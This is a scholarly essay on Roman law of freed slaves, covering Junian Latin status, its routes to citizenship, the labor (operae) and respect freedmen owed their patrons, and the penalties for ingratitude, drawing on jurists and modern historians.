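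### Informal freedom before the lex Junia

Until a statute called the lex Junia changed the law, an informally freed slave remained legally a slave and lived in freedom only because the owner allowed it. If the owner tried to take him back by force, the praetor stopped it. But the praetor protected only the slave's person. According to the *Fragmentum Dositheanum*, a legal handbook that survives in part, whatever the slave acquired still belonged to the owner.

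Free grain may have given owners another reason to free slaves informally. In 58 BC the politician Clodius abolished the charge for the grain ration at Rome. The historian Cassius Dio, writing more than two centuries later, reports that owners freed many slaves in expectation of the handout, and that Pompey, then in charge of the grain supply, wanted to list them. In a chapter of his co-edited volume, López Barja infers that many owners freed these slaves informally, let the state feed them and then reclaimed them, until the praetor stopped this. This is plausible, but Dio does not say how the owners freed the slaves, and no source dates the praetor's protection.

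### A legal fiction and its exception

The lex Junia treated informally freed slaves as if they were freeborn citizens who had left Rome to settle in a Latin colony. Such colonists had given up Roman citizenship for Latin status, which carried some rights under Roman private law. The same status came to cover slaves freed too young and slaves whose owner lacked full title under civil law, for example because he had bought them without the proper ceremony and had held them for less than a year.

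On its own, this fiction would have cost patrons money. A master kept a slave's peculium when the slave died, but a Junian Latin died free, and the rules that gave a patron a claim on a citizen freedman's estate did not cover Latins. Gaius (3.56) explains that the drafter therefore added a clause giving the estate to whoever had freed the Latin, as if the statute had never passed. In the translation printed by López Barja and colleagues, the patron takes it "in a certain sense as being a slave's peculium."

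Historians disagree about the date of the lex Junia. Only Justinian's textbook calls it the lex Junia *Norbana*, which points to AD 19, when a Junius and a Norbanus were consuls. The other sources call it only the "lex Junia," and many scholars prefer 25 or 17 BC. Luigi Pellecchi, a legal historian writing in the same volume, dates it after the lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4. He notes that Gaius found the earlier law's wording unclear on the estates of people who would have been Latins, which would make sense if Latin freedom did not yet exist. López Barja dates the lex Junia before the lex Aelia Sentia because he sees it as a response to the troubles of the late Republic. If Pellecchi is right, slaves freed too young between AD 4 and 19 had only the praetor's protection.

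### Living free and dying as a slave

A Junian Latin could own property, trade and make contracts under Roman law. He could not be a guardian under a will. He could take an inheritance or legacy from a citizen only if he became a citizen himself within a hundred days, though Gaius notes that he could receive property through a trust. The jurists disagreed about whether Latins had a general right to marry citizens. Latins appear to have had no share in the grain ration.

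Informally freed slaves owed their patron the same respect that other freed people did, and they needed permission to sue him. It is uncertain whether they also owed him labor, because no source mentions it. López Barja thinks they probably did, but Pellecchi argues that the patron's claim to their whole estate took the place of labor.

A Latin differed from a citizen freedman mainly in what happened to his property when he died. A citizen freedman's patron often received only part of the estate. If a Latin baker died leaving an oven, two slaves and some cash, worth 20,000 sesterces in all, his patron took everything, even if the baker had a wife and three children who had worked in the shop. The baker could not avoid this by making a will. Pellecchi suspects that he could not give the property away during his lifetime either, since a slave could not give away his peculium, but this is a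 guess about a lost part of the statute. In the fifth century the Christian writer Salvian complained that such people "live as freeborn, and die as slaves."

A still lower class, the *dediticii*, consisted of the chained or branded slaves whom the lex Aelia Sentia permanently barred from citizenship. The statute gave them the status of foreign enemies who had surrendered unconditionally, so they belonged to no citizen body and could not make a will.

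### Routes to citizenship

Latins could become citizens in several ways. Most of the requirements in the table come from Gaius, but the rule on three births comes from a handbook attributed to Ulpian.

| Route | What it required |
|---|---|
| Second manumission | A Latin over thirty, and an owner with full title who freed him again by the rod, the census or a will |
| One-year-old child | A marriage before seven citizen witnesses, and proof to a magistrate that a child of the marriage had reached the age of one |
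| The watch at Rome | Six years' service under a law of AD 24, later three |
| Shipping grain | A seagoing ship that held at least 10,000 *modii* (about 67 tonnes) and carried grain to Rome for six years |
| Building a house | A fortune of at least 200,000 sesterces, with at least half of it spent on a house in Rome |
| Milling | A mill in Rome that ground at least 100 *modii* (about 670 kilograms) of grain a day for three years |
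| Three births | A woman who had borne three children |
| Grant by the emperor | A successful petition, with the patron's consent if the grant was to have full effect |

The public services that earned citizenship mostly suited men who had money or lived in Rome. Men without money could join the watch, which fought fires and patrolled the streets at night. Once the required service had fallen to three years, a Latin who enlisted at twenty could be a citizen at twenty-three. Claudius offered citizenship for shipping, Nero for building and Trajan for milling, to draw private money into the capital's food supply and housing.

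A second manumission cost less, but the patron and a suitable magistrate had to be in the same place. Few Latins had a patron with the connections to arrange this. One who did was Calpurnius Fabatus, the grandfather of Pliny the Younger's wife, who had freed some slaves among friends at Como in northern Italy. Pliny, a senator whose letters survive, asked his friend Calestrius Tiro to detour there on his way to govern a province in Spain, so that Fabatus could free them again by the rod.

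The epitaph of Lucilia Calibe, a freedwoman from Corfinium in central Italy, may record another case. She died at forty and is described as "twice made free" (*bis libera facta*). The inscription's first editor thought the second freedom was death. López Barja de Quiroga (2018), in *La onomástica de los Latini Iuniani*, takes it as a second manumission, because in the verse her services have just won over her mistress, and death then cuts her rewards short. His reading fits the lines better, though neither is certain. A second manumission was useful only to a Latin. Scott (1932), in *The Enactments of Justinian*, translates a ruling of Diocletian that repeating a manumission added nothing for someone who was already a citizen.

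### Venidius Ennychus of Herculaneum

Wax tablets found at Herculaneum in 1939 document one Junian Latin's progress to citizenship. Lucius Venidius Ennychus first appears in November of AD 40 or 41, lending 1,800 sesterces, and he already has the three names of a freedman. In 47 he bought a slave called Olympias. He married Livia Acte, also a Junian Latin, and in July 60 he formally declared the birth of their daughter.

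Once his daughter had passed her first birthday, Ennychus could use the child route to citizenship. The town council of Herculaneum confirmed the facts by decree and sent envoys to Rome, and on 22 March AD 62 the praetor declared him and his wife citizens. Until about AD 75, this route was open only to Latins freed before they were thirty. López Barja de Quiroga therefore puts Ennychus's birth between about AD 15 and 20, so he would have been in his forties when he became a citizen.

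Ennychus had been a Latin for more than twenty years. If he had died in February 62, his patron or the patron's heirs would have taken the money he had lent and the slave he had bought, and his daughter would have received nothing. Four years after he was granted citizenship, a local magistrate appointed him guardian of a woman, and in 69 he was still witnessing documents.

López Barja de Quiroga concludes from the case that the route to citizenship through a child was harder than it looks, and that very few Latins outside Rome could have arranged an embassy. But the tablets do not record why the freedman waited so long. He may have had no earlier child who lived for a year, in which case the procedure did not cause the delay. His patron does not appear in the documents, which suggests that a Latin could complete this route without his patron's help.

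### Pliny's inherited Latins

A Latin who had no child and could not afford a ship or a house depended more on other people's goodwill. In one example, from Pliny's correspondence with Trajan (10.104–105), Valerius Paulinus passed over his own son and left his friend Pliny the rights over his Latins. Under a senate decree of AD 42, the *senatus consultum Largianum*, a patron's children had first claim to the estates of his Latins unless he had disinherited them by name. Paulinus could therefore treat whatever his Latins might leave as an asset and give it to a friend.

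Pliny at first asked Trajan to make only three of these Latins citizens: Gaius Valerius Astraeus, Gaius Valerius Dionysius and Gaius Valerius Aper. He feared that asking for all of them at once would be excessive. Trajan agreed, and promised to do the same for any others Pliny named. The request was generous, since Pliny stood to inherit less from a citizen than from a Latin. But although he had never owned these people, he now decided which of them became citizens and when. No source records how many others were waiting.

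Trajan also protected patrons whose freedmen bypassed them. If a Latin obtained citizenship from the emperor without his patron's knowledge or against his wishes, he was a citizen during his life but counted as a Latin at his death, so the patron still took the whole estate. In other petitions Pliny was careful to mention that the patrons had agreed.

Some scholars think Pliny arranged these letters to make himself and Trajan look good. López Barja de Quiroga allows that Pliny may have invented the three names as a joke about Petronius's novel, the *Satyricon*. The legal details still had to be believable to Roman readers, so the letters remain good evidence for how the system worked.

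### Why Latins stayed dependent

Tacitus reports that in a debate on ungrateful freedmen during Nero's reign, some senators argued that there were two kinds of manumission so that a patron could reconsider or grant a further favor. They said that a freedman whose patron had not freed him formally, with the rod, was still held by a bond of slavery.

The patron also had a financial reason to delay a second manumission, which would make his freedman a citizen. He could expect the whole estate if the freedman died a Latin, and the change might reduce his share. The Latin had an equally strong reason to pay for citizenship. He could not leave his savings to his children, so he lost little by spending them to become a citizen, and he could then leave his children some of what he earned afterward. Roth argues that masters exploited this by holding out citizenship as a rarer prize than freedom. On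 her account, a patron could charge once for freedom and again for citizenship.

The rules make this kind of bargain likely, but they do not show how often patrons struck it. Pellecchi doubts that the lex Junia was designed to profit patrons. A Latin could escape the patron's full claim through the child route, and Gaius describes the law as a benefit to the freed slaves, with the estate clause added to prevent a loss to patrons. Pellecchi's argument about the law's purpose is persuasive, but a patron could still take advantage of the law.

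### How many Junian Latins were there?

The historian Paul Weaver called Junian Latins a "black hole" in the evidence because he thought they were numerous but almost impossible to identify. Latins used three names, as citizens did, and their tombstones do not state their status. Weaver selected 300 inscriptions from Rome that named a child and at least one parent who was or had been a slave. He estimated that roughly equal numbers of these children had died as Latins and as citizens. Beryl Rawson, a historian of the Roman family, had earlier thought it unlikely that all such freed children were Latins, since the epitaphs show no sign of two classes.

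In a few cases, the freed slave's legal status is fairly clear. Valeria Fortunata, a freedwoman who died at the age of four, was almost certainly a Latin. Her father had only one name and was probably a slave, which rules out the child route. Her mother had a different family name, so she had not freed Valeria as her own child before the council.

López Barja de Quiroga gives three reasons for thinking Latins were common. At least 33 laws, senate decrees and imperial rulings dealt with them. Formal manumission by a living owner was difficult for anyone who lived far from a praetor or governor. And most of the freed people in Alföldy's study of tombstones had died before thirty, so they had started as Latins unless a council had approved their release.

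The last argument is the strongest, but the tombstones are a selective sample, and they rarely show who had obtained a council's approval or become a citizen later. In a 2016 study estimating the spread of Roman citizenship, Myles Lavan found considerable uncertainty about both the share of freed slaves who became Latins and the share of Latins later promoted to citizenship. Nobody can put a reliable figure on the Latins, but they were probably a large group, and the common statement that Rome made its freed slaves citizens needs qualifying.

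### Justinian's abolition of 531

Latin freedom lasted more than five hundred years. It probably became less common after the early fourth century, when Constantine made full citizenship easier to grant by allowing owners to free slaves in church. Justinian ended it in 531 (Code 7.6), having already abolished the class of dediticii.

Justinian gave several reasons for abolishing Latin status. He thought it absurd to keep a status modelled on the Latin colonies when those colonies had long since disappeared. He also said that the lex Junia, the decree of AD 42 and Trajan's edict had caused great legal difficulties, although the books were full of rules that hardly ever came up in practice. In his textbook, he also objected that a Latin lost his freedom at the moment he died.

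Justinian kept some of the informal methods and made them lead to citizenship. An owner could make a slave a citizen by a letter or a declaration among friends if five witnesses took part. A slave woman became a citizen if her master married her to a free man and gave her a dowry. Justinian's editors then removed references to the Latins from the older texts they collected, so most of what historians know about the Latins' rights comes from Gaius and two short, incomplete handbooks.

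## What labor did freed slaves owe, and how was it limited?

Operae were days of labor that freed slaves owed to a patron, their former master. The duty applied mainly to people whom a living owner had freed without payment, and even they owed the work only if they had sworn or promised it after gaining their freedom. Praetors and jurists limited what a patron could ask of them, and Augustus's marriage laws released freedmen who had children.

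### An oath sworn after freedom

Modestinus held that nobody could force a freedman to work if he had promised nothing, even if he had been helping his patron voluntarily for some time.

A slave could not take on a legal debt, so an oath he swore before his release did not bind him in law. According to the jurist Venuleius, in a passage discussed by Nicosia (2013) in *Promissio iurata liberti?*, masters demanded one anyway because it put the slave under a religious duty to swear again once he was free. Courts enforced the second oath. A freedman who refused to swear it broke his word to the gods but owed his patron no labor. Venuleius notes that lawyers had once been unsure whether the first oath alone was enough. He wanted the second oath to follow manumission immediately, whereas Ulpian considered it binding even if the freedman swore it later.

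A freedman could bind himself to work for his patron either by oath or by *stipulatio*, a formal contract in which the patron asked whether he promised the work and he answered that he did. In an oath, only the freedman spoke. Gaius wrote that the freedman's oath was the only one in Roman law that created a debt. Nicosia shows that the jurists kept the oath and the contract apart, though modern textbooks often call the freedman's act a "sworn promise."

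Whether a freedman bound himself to work by oath or by promise could matter. A slave owned jointly by two patrons could receive the freedman's promise on their behalf, but the freedman apparently had to swear an oath to the patrons themselves. According to Gaius, a debt of labor created by oath ended if the patron let another man adopt him and so came under that man's legal power. Most of the patron's other assets passed to the adoptive father.

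Ulpian allowed a patron to claim operae from a freed child who had not reached puberty if the child was a copyist, an accountant, an actor or an attendant who reminded the patron of people's names.

### What counted as a day

Paul defined an *opera*, the singular of *operae*, as a day's work. Half a day did not count, so a freedman who had worked for six hours in the morning still owed the whole day, according to Pomponius.

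The patron chose the day of work and notified the freedman. If the freedman did not appear, the patron could sue only after the day was over. He then claimed the value of the day's work in money, because nobody can work on a past day. If the freedman was ill, the patron lost that day's work.

Pomponius, following the jurist Aristo, compared a claim for operae to a claim for money lent. He was discussing who could sue after a patron's death, but the comparison gives some ancient support to Koops's view that a freedman used operae to pay off the price of his freedom.

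The rule against half-days caused a difficulty when a slave had belonged to two owners, who both became his patrons. Celsus, a jurist of the early second century, held that if a freedman had sworn a thousand days to two patrons, each was owed 500 full days rather than half of every day. Labeo, however, had allowed a patron to claim part of a day. Nicosia reconciles the two opinions with an explanation by the legal historian Wolfgang Waldstein. A day that the freedman could still work was indivisible, but once it had passed, the patron was claiming money, which could be divided. For example, if a freedman owed three days to two patrons, each could have one full day. If he never worked the third, each could claim half its value.

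The thousand days of labor in Celsus's case came to four years of full-time work, at 250 working days a year. Koops reports that slaves in the second century cost between 200 and 1,000 days' wages, although some in Egypt cost more. If a freedman's day of labor was worth an ordinary day's wage, a thousand days would have repaid the full price of most slaves. But Celsus may have picked a round number, so the case does not show how much labor patrons normally asked for.

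Two patrons could also make conflicting demands on a freedman. If they deliberately went to different provinces and both summoned him at once, Julian did not hold him liable for failing to appear. If they lived in different towns, Julian expected them to agree on dates. Otherwise a man who could have cleared his debt with ten days' work would have to work five days for one patron and pay the other for five. Gaius noted that a freedman could sometimes serve both at the same time. A copyist, for example, could copy books for one patron while looking after the house of the other, who was travelling.

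### Attendance and trade work

The jurists distinguished personal attendance (*operae officiales*) from work in a trade (*operae fabriles*), such as painting. They never defined attendance precisely. In *The Patron-Freedwoman Relationship in Roman Law*, Perry (2013) takes it to mean waiting on the patron in person.

A freedman owed personal attendance to one particular person. If he swore to serve "my patron or Lucius Titius," serving Titius did not reduce what he owed his patron, because Pomponius regarded attending Titius as a different service. Trade work was more like a money debt. A painter could work off the days he owed by painting for someone his patron had named, and Ulpian also allowed another craftsman to do the work in his place.

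The distinction also determined what the patron's heirs could claim after his death. Any heir, even an outsider, could claim the trade work, but an outsider could not claim future days of attendance. The patron's children had stronger claims. Ulpian let a son take over his father's lawsuit for operae even if he was not an heir, unless his father had disinherited him. Gaius, however, thought that a freedman's promise to the patron alone benefited only those children who became heirs.

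### From open-ended service to a fixed number of days

Servius, a jurist of the first century BC, wrote that in earlier times patrons made "very harsh demands" on freed people as repayment for the great benefit of freedom and citizenship. Ulpian reports this in a passage Perry translates. Perry thinks most freedwomen before the second century BC probably kept living with their patrons and doing much the same work as before.

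In about 118 BC the praetor Rutilius announced that he would give patrons only two kinds of claim against their freedmen. One was for labor. The other was for a partner's share of the freedman's property, where the freedman had agreed to give one if he failed to show his patron respect.

A partnership could burden a freedman more than owing a fixed number of days' work, because he could never finish paying it off and his patron received more as his earnings grew. Later praetors replaced it with a right for the patron to a share of the freedman's estate at his death. By the time of Augustus, Labeo regarded any partnership that a patron imposed in return for freedom as void.

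It is unclear how much the edict of Rutilius reduced the work that freed people did. Ulpian says the praetor made rules on operae because patrons were oppressing their freedmen with excessive demands. But Rutilius did not set a maximum number of days, and Perry points out that little stopped a patron from bargaining for a great many. Still, Servius described the worst demands as a thing of the past, which suggests that conditions had improved by his day. The clearer change was that a freedman now owed what he had agreed to and could work for himself the rest of the time.

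### Labor instead of money

The praetor also refused to enforce promises, including promises to pay money, that a patron had demanded from his freedman only to make freedom burdensome. A patron who collected the money anyway lost the right to override the freedman's will.

In one of Paul's cases, a freedman had promised to pay twenty sesterces if he failed to give ten days' work. The praetor treated this as a promise of the work alone, so the patron could claim the value of the ten days but not the agreed sum. If the ten days were worth thirty sesterces, however, the freedman owed thirty, because Paul thought a freedman could not reject the agreement as unfair and also rely on it to limit his debt.

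A freedman could agree to give either labor or money. The jurist Paul saw nothing illegal in a promise of a hundred days' work or five gold pieces for each day. Another jurist, Terentius Clemens, explained that the freedman could always free himself from such a promise by working. Paul's figures are probably a lawyer's example. A gold piece was worth 25 denarii, so missing two days would have cost 250 denarii, as much as one young slave in Egypt paid for freedom. At that price the freedman had little real choice, and the money would have served as a penalty for not working.

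The preference for labor also made the jurists wary of patrons who hired out their freedmen. Julian allowed it when the patron had no other way to benefit from the work. A man of moderate means who had freed a comic actor could hire him out because he could not stage plays for himself. Doctors, who often freed slaves who were also doctors, could hire them out too. But if a patron could have used the services himself and preferred to hire them out, Julian regarded him as taking money from his freedman. Perry concludes that the jurists saw operae mainly as service to the former owner and only secondarily as a source of profit.

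A patron could still have his freedman work for his friends. Julian held that an actor had to perform without pay at parties given by his patron's friends, and that a doctor had to treat those friends for free. He reasoned that a patron would otherwise have to be constantly giving parties or falling ill to get any use out of his freedmen.

### Limits on the work

The work had to be honorable and safe. Callistratus gave two examples. A freedwoman who had been a prostitute as a slave did not owe her patron that work, even if she stayed in the trade. A man who had fought in the arena did not have to fight for his patron, because that would endanger his life. Perry infers from the first example that patrons normally claimed trade work from freedwomen, since otherwise prostitution would not have needed to be excluded.

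A patron could benefit from skills a freedman learned after leaving slavery. If a porter became a goldsmith, he owed his days of work as a goldsmith, which were worth more. If a freedman took up a disreputable trade, he owed only the work he could have done when he was freed. If he gave up his trade altogether, Callistratus expected him to do something that suited his position, such as living with his patron, travelling with him or managing the patron's business.

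Paul required the work to suit the age, rank, health, needs and way of life of both the freed slave and the patron. A patron could not demand heavy labor from a frail old man. Freedwomen over fifty owed no labor, but men seem to have had no equivalent exemption. If a freedwoman rose to a rank that made serving her patron improper, her obligation ended automatically.

The jurists disagreed about who had to feed the freedman while he worked. Sabinus, writing in the first century AD, expected the freedman to feed and clothe himself, and required the patron to feed him only if the freedman could not afford food. Javolenus held that a patron could not impose labor (operae) on the condition that the freedman fed himself. Neratius let the patron choose between feeding the freedman and leaving him enough time to earn his living. On that view, a patron who wanted a freedman for a whole month would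 usually have had to feed him, while one who called him for a day now and then would not. In every case the freedman also needed time to rest and care for his body.

A freedman did the work he owed where his patron lived. According to Proculus, a freedman in the provinces had to come to Rome if his patron called him there, but the travel days counted toward the work he owed. If the patron called him for thirty days and the trip took ten, the patron received twenty days of work. Javolenus also required the patron to pay for food and transport. A freedman did not have to follow a patron who was wandering around the world.

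Some freedmen swore to give as many days of work as the patron thought right. Celsus held that the patron's decision counted only if it was fair, because a freedman who left the number to his patron expected reasonable treatment and had not meant to bind himself without limit.

### The doctor's freedmen

Alfenus records the case of a doctor who had freed several slaves trained in medicine. The doctor thought he would have more patients if they did not practice, so he wanted them to follow him around instead of working for themselves. The answer was that he could require this, as long as he gave them only honorable tasks and let them rest at midday and look after their dignity and health.

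If the freedmen refused, however, they owed only what their labor was worth, not the profit the doctor had hoped to make by keeping them away from patients. Suppose a freedman's day of work was worth 4 sesterces, and keeping him from his own patients would have earned the doctor another 10. If he refused, he owed 4. If he earned 6 from his own patients that day, he could pay the doctor and keep 2.

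The doctor could therefore use operae to suppress competition only if his freedmen cooperated or had little business of their own, and presumably only on the days they owed him. A freedman who had promised a hundred days could practice for the rest of the year.

Two centuries later, Scaevola considered a similar case, in which a clothing merchant did not want his freedman to open the same kind of business in the same town and the same place. Scaevola saw no reason to stop the freedman, provided the business did his patron no harm. That condition could remove most of the apparent freedom, since a rival shop nearby would usually take some of the merchant's customers. But Scaevola did not suggest that a freedman needed his patron's permission to trade.

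### Release through children

Augustus's marriage laws released a freedman from operae if he had two children in his legal power, or one aged five. The release also covered any gifts or other services he had promised in return for his freedom. Nicosia reads the statute as denying this release to freedmen who performed on stage or hired themselves out to fight wild beasts.

Children born while their mother was a slave did not count, because the children had to be in their father's legal power. Freedwomen could not use this rule, because a mother had no such power over her children. They could, however, gain release by marrying with their male patron's consent.

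Jurists interpreted the release generously. A child who had died still counted, so a freedman who lost one child and later had another could be free of his obligation. The release cancelled overdue days of work as well as future ones, and it applied even if the patron had already sued. It also covered anyone who had guaranteed the freedman's work. But once a court had given judgment, the freedman owed money instead of labor, and having another child did not release him.

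For example, a freedman who had promised 300 days of work and done 100 when his second child was born no longer owed the other 200, including any he had missed. If a court had already ordered him to pay for 50 missed days, he still owed that money but not the remaining 150 days.

This gave patrons a reason to call in the days early. Suppose a man freed at thirty had promised a thousand days, and his patron called for fifty a year. He would need twenty years to finish. But if he had a child at thirty-two who survived to five, he would be free of operae at thirty-seven, having worked 350 days. A patron who called for more days each year would still have had to leave him time to earn a living, or else feed him. The release did not end the freedman's other duties, and Papinian stressed that he still had to respect his patron.

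### How often did patrons collect operae?

The jurists clearly regarded operae, the labor a freed slave promised under oath, as an ordinary part of manumission. If someone freed a slave he had received by mistake, Paul counted the promised labor and the prospect of an inheritance as part of that person's gain. We cannot tell from the number of Digest fragments on operae how many freed people swore the oath or how many patrons enforced it.

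Inscriptions record the work freed people did, but rarely why they did it. Groen-Vallinga (2017), in *The Roman world of work*, estimates that freed people supplied about a fifth to a third of the labor in wealthy urban households. One freedwoman, Iulia Elate, attended Augustus's wife Livia. Her husband apparently came from the same household, which gave her a reason to stay whether or not she had promised any days of labor.

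Other freed slaves left their former masters. Marcus Avidius Aesopus, a cabinetmaker at Capua in southern Italy, built a separate tomb for himself and his wife, Avidia Zosima. They had probably been slaves in the same household. His epitaph gives his trade but does not mention any labor he owed.

Groen-Vallinga argues that patrons and freed people kept up economic ties with or without formal operae (promised labor). The freedman Modestinus describes fits this view, since he worked for his patron without having promised anything, and his work would have looked the same to others as labor owed under oath.

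According to Koops, the number of days a freedman owed was negotiable. Some owners may have asked for only a few days, or none, from a slave they expected to keep working for them. A patron had little need to count days if his freedman still lived in his house, but he would have needed the oath more with a freedman like Aesopus, who had set up on his own.

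## What did respect for a patron require, and how was ingratitude punished?

Most freed people owed their patron respect (*obsequium*) for life, even if they had promised no labor. A freedman needed permission to sue his patron, could not accuse him of a crime or testify against him, and had to support a patron who became poor. If a freedman failed in these duties, his patron could accuse him of ingratitude. In the early first century the usual penalty was apparently banishment, but by the end of the second century an ungrateful freedman could become a slave again.

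### Gratitude and law

In *Freedmen and their patrons*, Mouritsen (2011) writes that Romans thought a former slave still had the moral failings of slavery and needed his old master's guidance. Freedom was a favor, and the gratitude the freedman owed for it replaced his master's ownership. According to Perry, the early Romans relied on good faith (*fides*) rather than law to regulate how freed people behaved. He adds that it is mainly modern scholars who use *obsequium* as a label for the whole set of later rules.

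A court could refuse to hear a freedman's lawsuits against his patron, order him to pay for his patron's food and, from AD 4, punish him if his patron accused him of ingratitude. It could not make him feel loyalty or affection for his patron.

The moral duty still affected what happened in court. In Scott's translation in *The Civil Law*, the jurist Paul defines an ungrateful freedman as one who does not show his patron proper respect, or who refuses to manage his patron's property or be guardian to his children. "Proper respect" is so vague that a judge had to rely on what respectable people expected. The duty to manage property also fits poorly with Modestinus's rule that a freedman who had promised no labor owed none. A patron could not sue such a freedman for days of work, but he could apparently call it ingratitude if the freedman refused to manage his property when needed.

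A patron could expect deference, but disobedience alone did not make a freed person ungrateful. Papinian held that a freedwoman was not ungrateful for practicing her trade against her patron's wishes (D. 37.15.11). Perry takes this patron to be a woman, though Scott's English translation does not show it. Ulpian likewise wrote that patrons should not stop their freedmen from doing lawful business.

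### Taking a patron to court

Under the praetor's edict, nobody could summon a parent or a patron to court without the praetor's permission. The rule also protected the patron's parents and children. A freedman who ignored it owed a penalty of fifty gold pieces, five times the price jurists usually gave for a slave in their examples. If he had no property, the city prefect could chastise him instead. The patron had a year to claim the money. Labeo thought the praetor should be lenient if the freedman changed his mind and dropped the suit.

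The jurists limited the ban on summoning a patron to court without permission. Paul held that a freedman's petition to the emperor or a governor did not count as a summons. A freedman who was guardian to a child could summon his own patroness on the child's behalf without permission. A slave freed by a city needed permission to sue the city itself, but not to sue its citizens.

Even with permission, a freedman could bring only some kinds of claim against his patron. The praetor normally refused any suit that would disgrace the patron. Julian ruled out claims for fraud or insult even if the patron sent a representative to court, because the public would still think badly of the patron. Paul ruled out claims for corrupting a slave.

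The restrictions also applied when the patron sued. A freedman could not defend himself by pleading that his patron had used fraud, force or fear. If a patron frightened his freedman into promising 500 sesterces and then sued for the money, the freedman needed another defense, such as that the patron had demanded the promise only to make his freedom burdensome.

A freedman could still recover an ordinary debt from his patron, but the court ordered the patron to pay only what he could afford. If a patron had borrowed 1,000 sesterces from his freedman and had 600 left, the judgment was for 600. These privileges ended when the freedman died, and his heir could sue the patron as any stranger could.

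Criminal cases were even more restricted. Perry explains that a freedman could not bring criminal charges or give evidence against his patron, and that no court could compel him to. This mattered because freedmen often managed their patrons' money and knew their private business.

### Supporting a patron in need

A patron who became poor could claim support from his freedman. Under Ulpian's rules, translated in *The Civil Law*, an arbiter valued the freedman's resources and set an amount in proportion to them. The freedman paid this amount as long as he could afford it and the patron needed it. A patron who could support himself received nothing, and Paul required proof that the patron was weak or poor enough to need monthly help with food.

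Judges could also order support for the patron's children, though less readily than for the patron. His parents could claim support only if he and his children were dead. The duty applied to freedwomen as well as freedmen, and a female patron's freedman had to support her children.

### Patrons and parents

Justinian's editors put respect for parents and respect for patrons under a single title of the Digest. Ulpian wrote that a son should always regard his father, and a freedman his patron, as "honorable and sacred." Children needed permission to sue a parent, just as freedmen did to sue a patron, and neither could bring claims for fraud or insult. Children also had to support parents in need. If a freedwoman had a child by her patron, neither she nor the child could summon the other to court, because she was the child's parent and the child was her patron's child.

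Perry concludes from these similarities that *obsequium* marked a close and unequal tie, as it did within a family, and was not meant to degrade freed people. The comparison explains the bars on lawsuits well, but the rest of the relationship less well. The jurist Tryphoninus held that a father who released his son from paternal power could not demand labor in return, even if the son had sworn to give it, because children owe their parents affection rather than services. The penalties also differed. The city prefect punished a son who insulted or struck his father, but the title contains no rule that would enslave him.

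### What a patron could do to a freedman

Under Roman law, an ordinary citizen could sue for insult (*iniuria*) if someone slapped him or shouted abuse at him in public. A freedman usually could not sue his patron for either.

A freedman who sued his patron for insult had to specify what the patron had done, so that the praetor could judge how serious it was (Ulpian, D. 47.10.7.2, translated by Perry). The praetor allowed the claim only if the insult was heinous, for example if the patron had treated him as a slave. Ulpian says the praetor should not tolerate a man who was a slave yesterday and is free today (*heri servum, hodie liberum*) complaining that his master had abused him, hit him lightly or corrected him. But the praetor should help the freedman if the patron had whipped him, beaten him with rods or seriously wounded him.

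The kind of punishment therefore mattered as well as the injury. Whips and rods were the typical punishment for slaves, so a patron who used them was treating the freedman as if he had never been freed, even if the wounds were slight. Ulpian did not think a light slap had that meaning. His examples do not cover everything between a light slap and a serious wound, so the praetor had to decide cases such as a beating with fists that left only bruises. Ulpian himself still calls the patron *dominus*, the word for a slave's owner.

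### The accusation of ingratitude

The lex Aelia Sentia of AD 4 let patrons bring a formal accusation against an ungrateful freedman. Perry lists insults, physical attacks and failure to support a needy patron among the grounds. Seneca thought that courts should not handle ingratitude in general, although they already heard such cases against freed people.

A freedman who had paid his master for his freedom could still be accused of ingratitude. Marcellus discussed the case of Titius, who bought a slave boy and freed him years later in return for payment. Titius's son and heir could accuse the freedman of ingratitude, because freeing him was a favor even though he had paid for it. Someone who had only acted as nominal buyer so that a slave could purchase his own freedom had no such claim to gratitude.

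The emperor Claudius, who ruled from 41 to 54, introduced a harsher penalty for freedmen who had put informers up to challenging their patron's civil status. They became the patron's slaves again. Claudius may have been so severe because a successful challenge could have shown that the patron was himself a slave or a freedman.

### The debate of AD 56

Two years after Claudius died, the senate considered letting patrons revoke the freedom of former slaves who had behaved badly. Tacitus reports that the proposal had plenty of support, but the consuls did not dare put it to a vote without consulting Nero. They wrote to tell him what the senate wanted, and he discussed it with a few advisers, who disagreed among themselves.

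Those in favor of returning guilty freedmen to slavery complained that freedom had made freedmen insolent, and that some even raised their hands against their patrons. They said an injured patron could only banish a freedman beyond the hundredth milestone, about 150 kilometers from Rome, which in practice meant sending him to the beaches of Campania. In all other legal cases, they said, patron and freedman were equals. They argued that a freedman could easily keep his freedom by remaining as obedient as he had been when he earned it, and that re-enslaving the guilty would use fear to control those whom kindness had not changed.

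The other side replied that the guilt of a few should not reduce the rights of all. Freedmen, they argued, made up much of the voting tribes, the staffs of magistrates and priests, and the city watch, and many knights and senators were descended from them. If the state set freedmen apart, everyone would see how few freeborn citizens there were. Informal manumission already left owners room to reconsider, so they should judge each slave on his merits and be slow to grant freedom they could not revoke.

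Supporters of the proposal wanted a master to be able to correct a mistake after freeing a slave, whereas opponents expected him to choose carefully beforehand. Under the supporters' argument about obedience, a freedman would also have had to keep earning his freedom for the rest of his life.

Nero sided with the opponents. He told the senate to consider each case separately when a patron accused a freedman, and to change nothing that applied to freedmen in general. *The Cost of Ingratitude* (2024) takes this to mean that a patron could still seek re-enslavement in an individual case. This reading is reasonable, but Tacitus does not say which penalties the senate could impose.

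Soon afterward Nero's aunt Domitia lost her freedman Paris, an actor and one of the emperor's drinking companions, because Nero had ordered a ruling that Paris was freeborn. Tacitus thought the ruling reflected badly on Nero. The emperor had just refused to weaken freedmen's rights in general, but he took away Domitia's rights as a patron to suit a favorite.

### Harsher penalties

In the early third century, Ulpian gave governors a scale of penalties for offenses against patrons. Governors were to hear patrons' complaints without delay.

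| Offense | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Failing in a duty to the patron or the patron's children | Light punishment, with a warning of worse for a second offense |
| Insult or abuse | Temporary exile |
| Physical violence | The mines |
| A malicious lawsuit, an attempted accusation or the use of an informer | The mines |

A sentence to the mines made a free person a slave of the state, so a violent freedman could lose his freedom without becoming his patron's property again. The last row also shows the risk a freedman took by going to court. He owed fifty gold pieces if he summoned his patron without permission, but he could be sent to the mines if the governor thought the case malicious.

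Modestinus adds that governors sometimes gave the patron part of an ungrateful freedman's property, or had the freedman whipped and then released. A patron who could not lawfully whip a freedman himself could therefore ask the governor to have it done, though the freedman got a hearing first.

Commodus, emperor from 180 to 192, made re-enslavement a penalty for a freedman who treated his patron rudely, beat him, or abandoned him in poverty or illness (D. 25.3.6.1). The freedman first returned to his patron's power and had to serve him as a master. If he did not learn from this, a magistrate sold him and gave the patron the price. A patron who had charged a slave for his freedom could therefore, in principle, collect payment for him twice.

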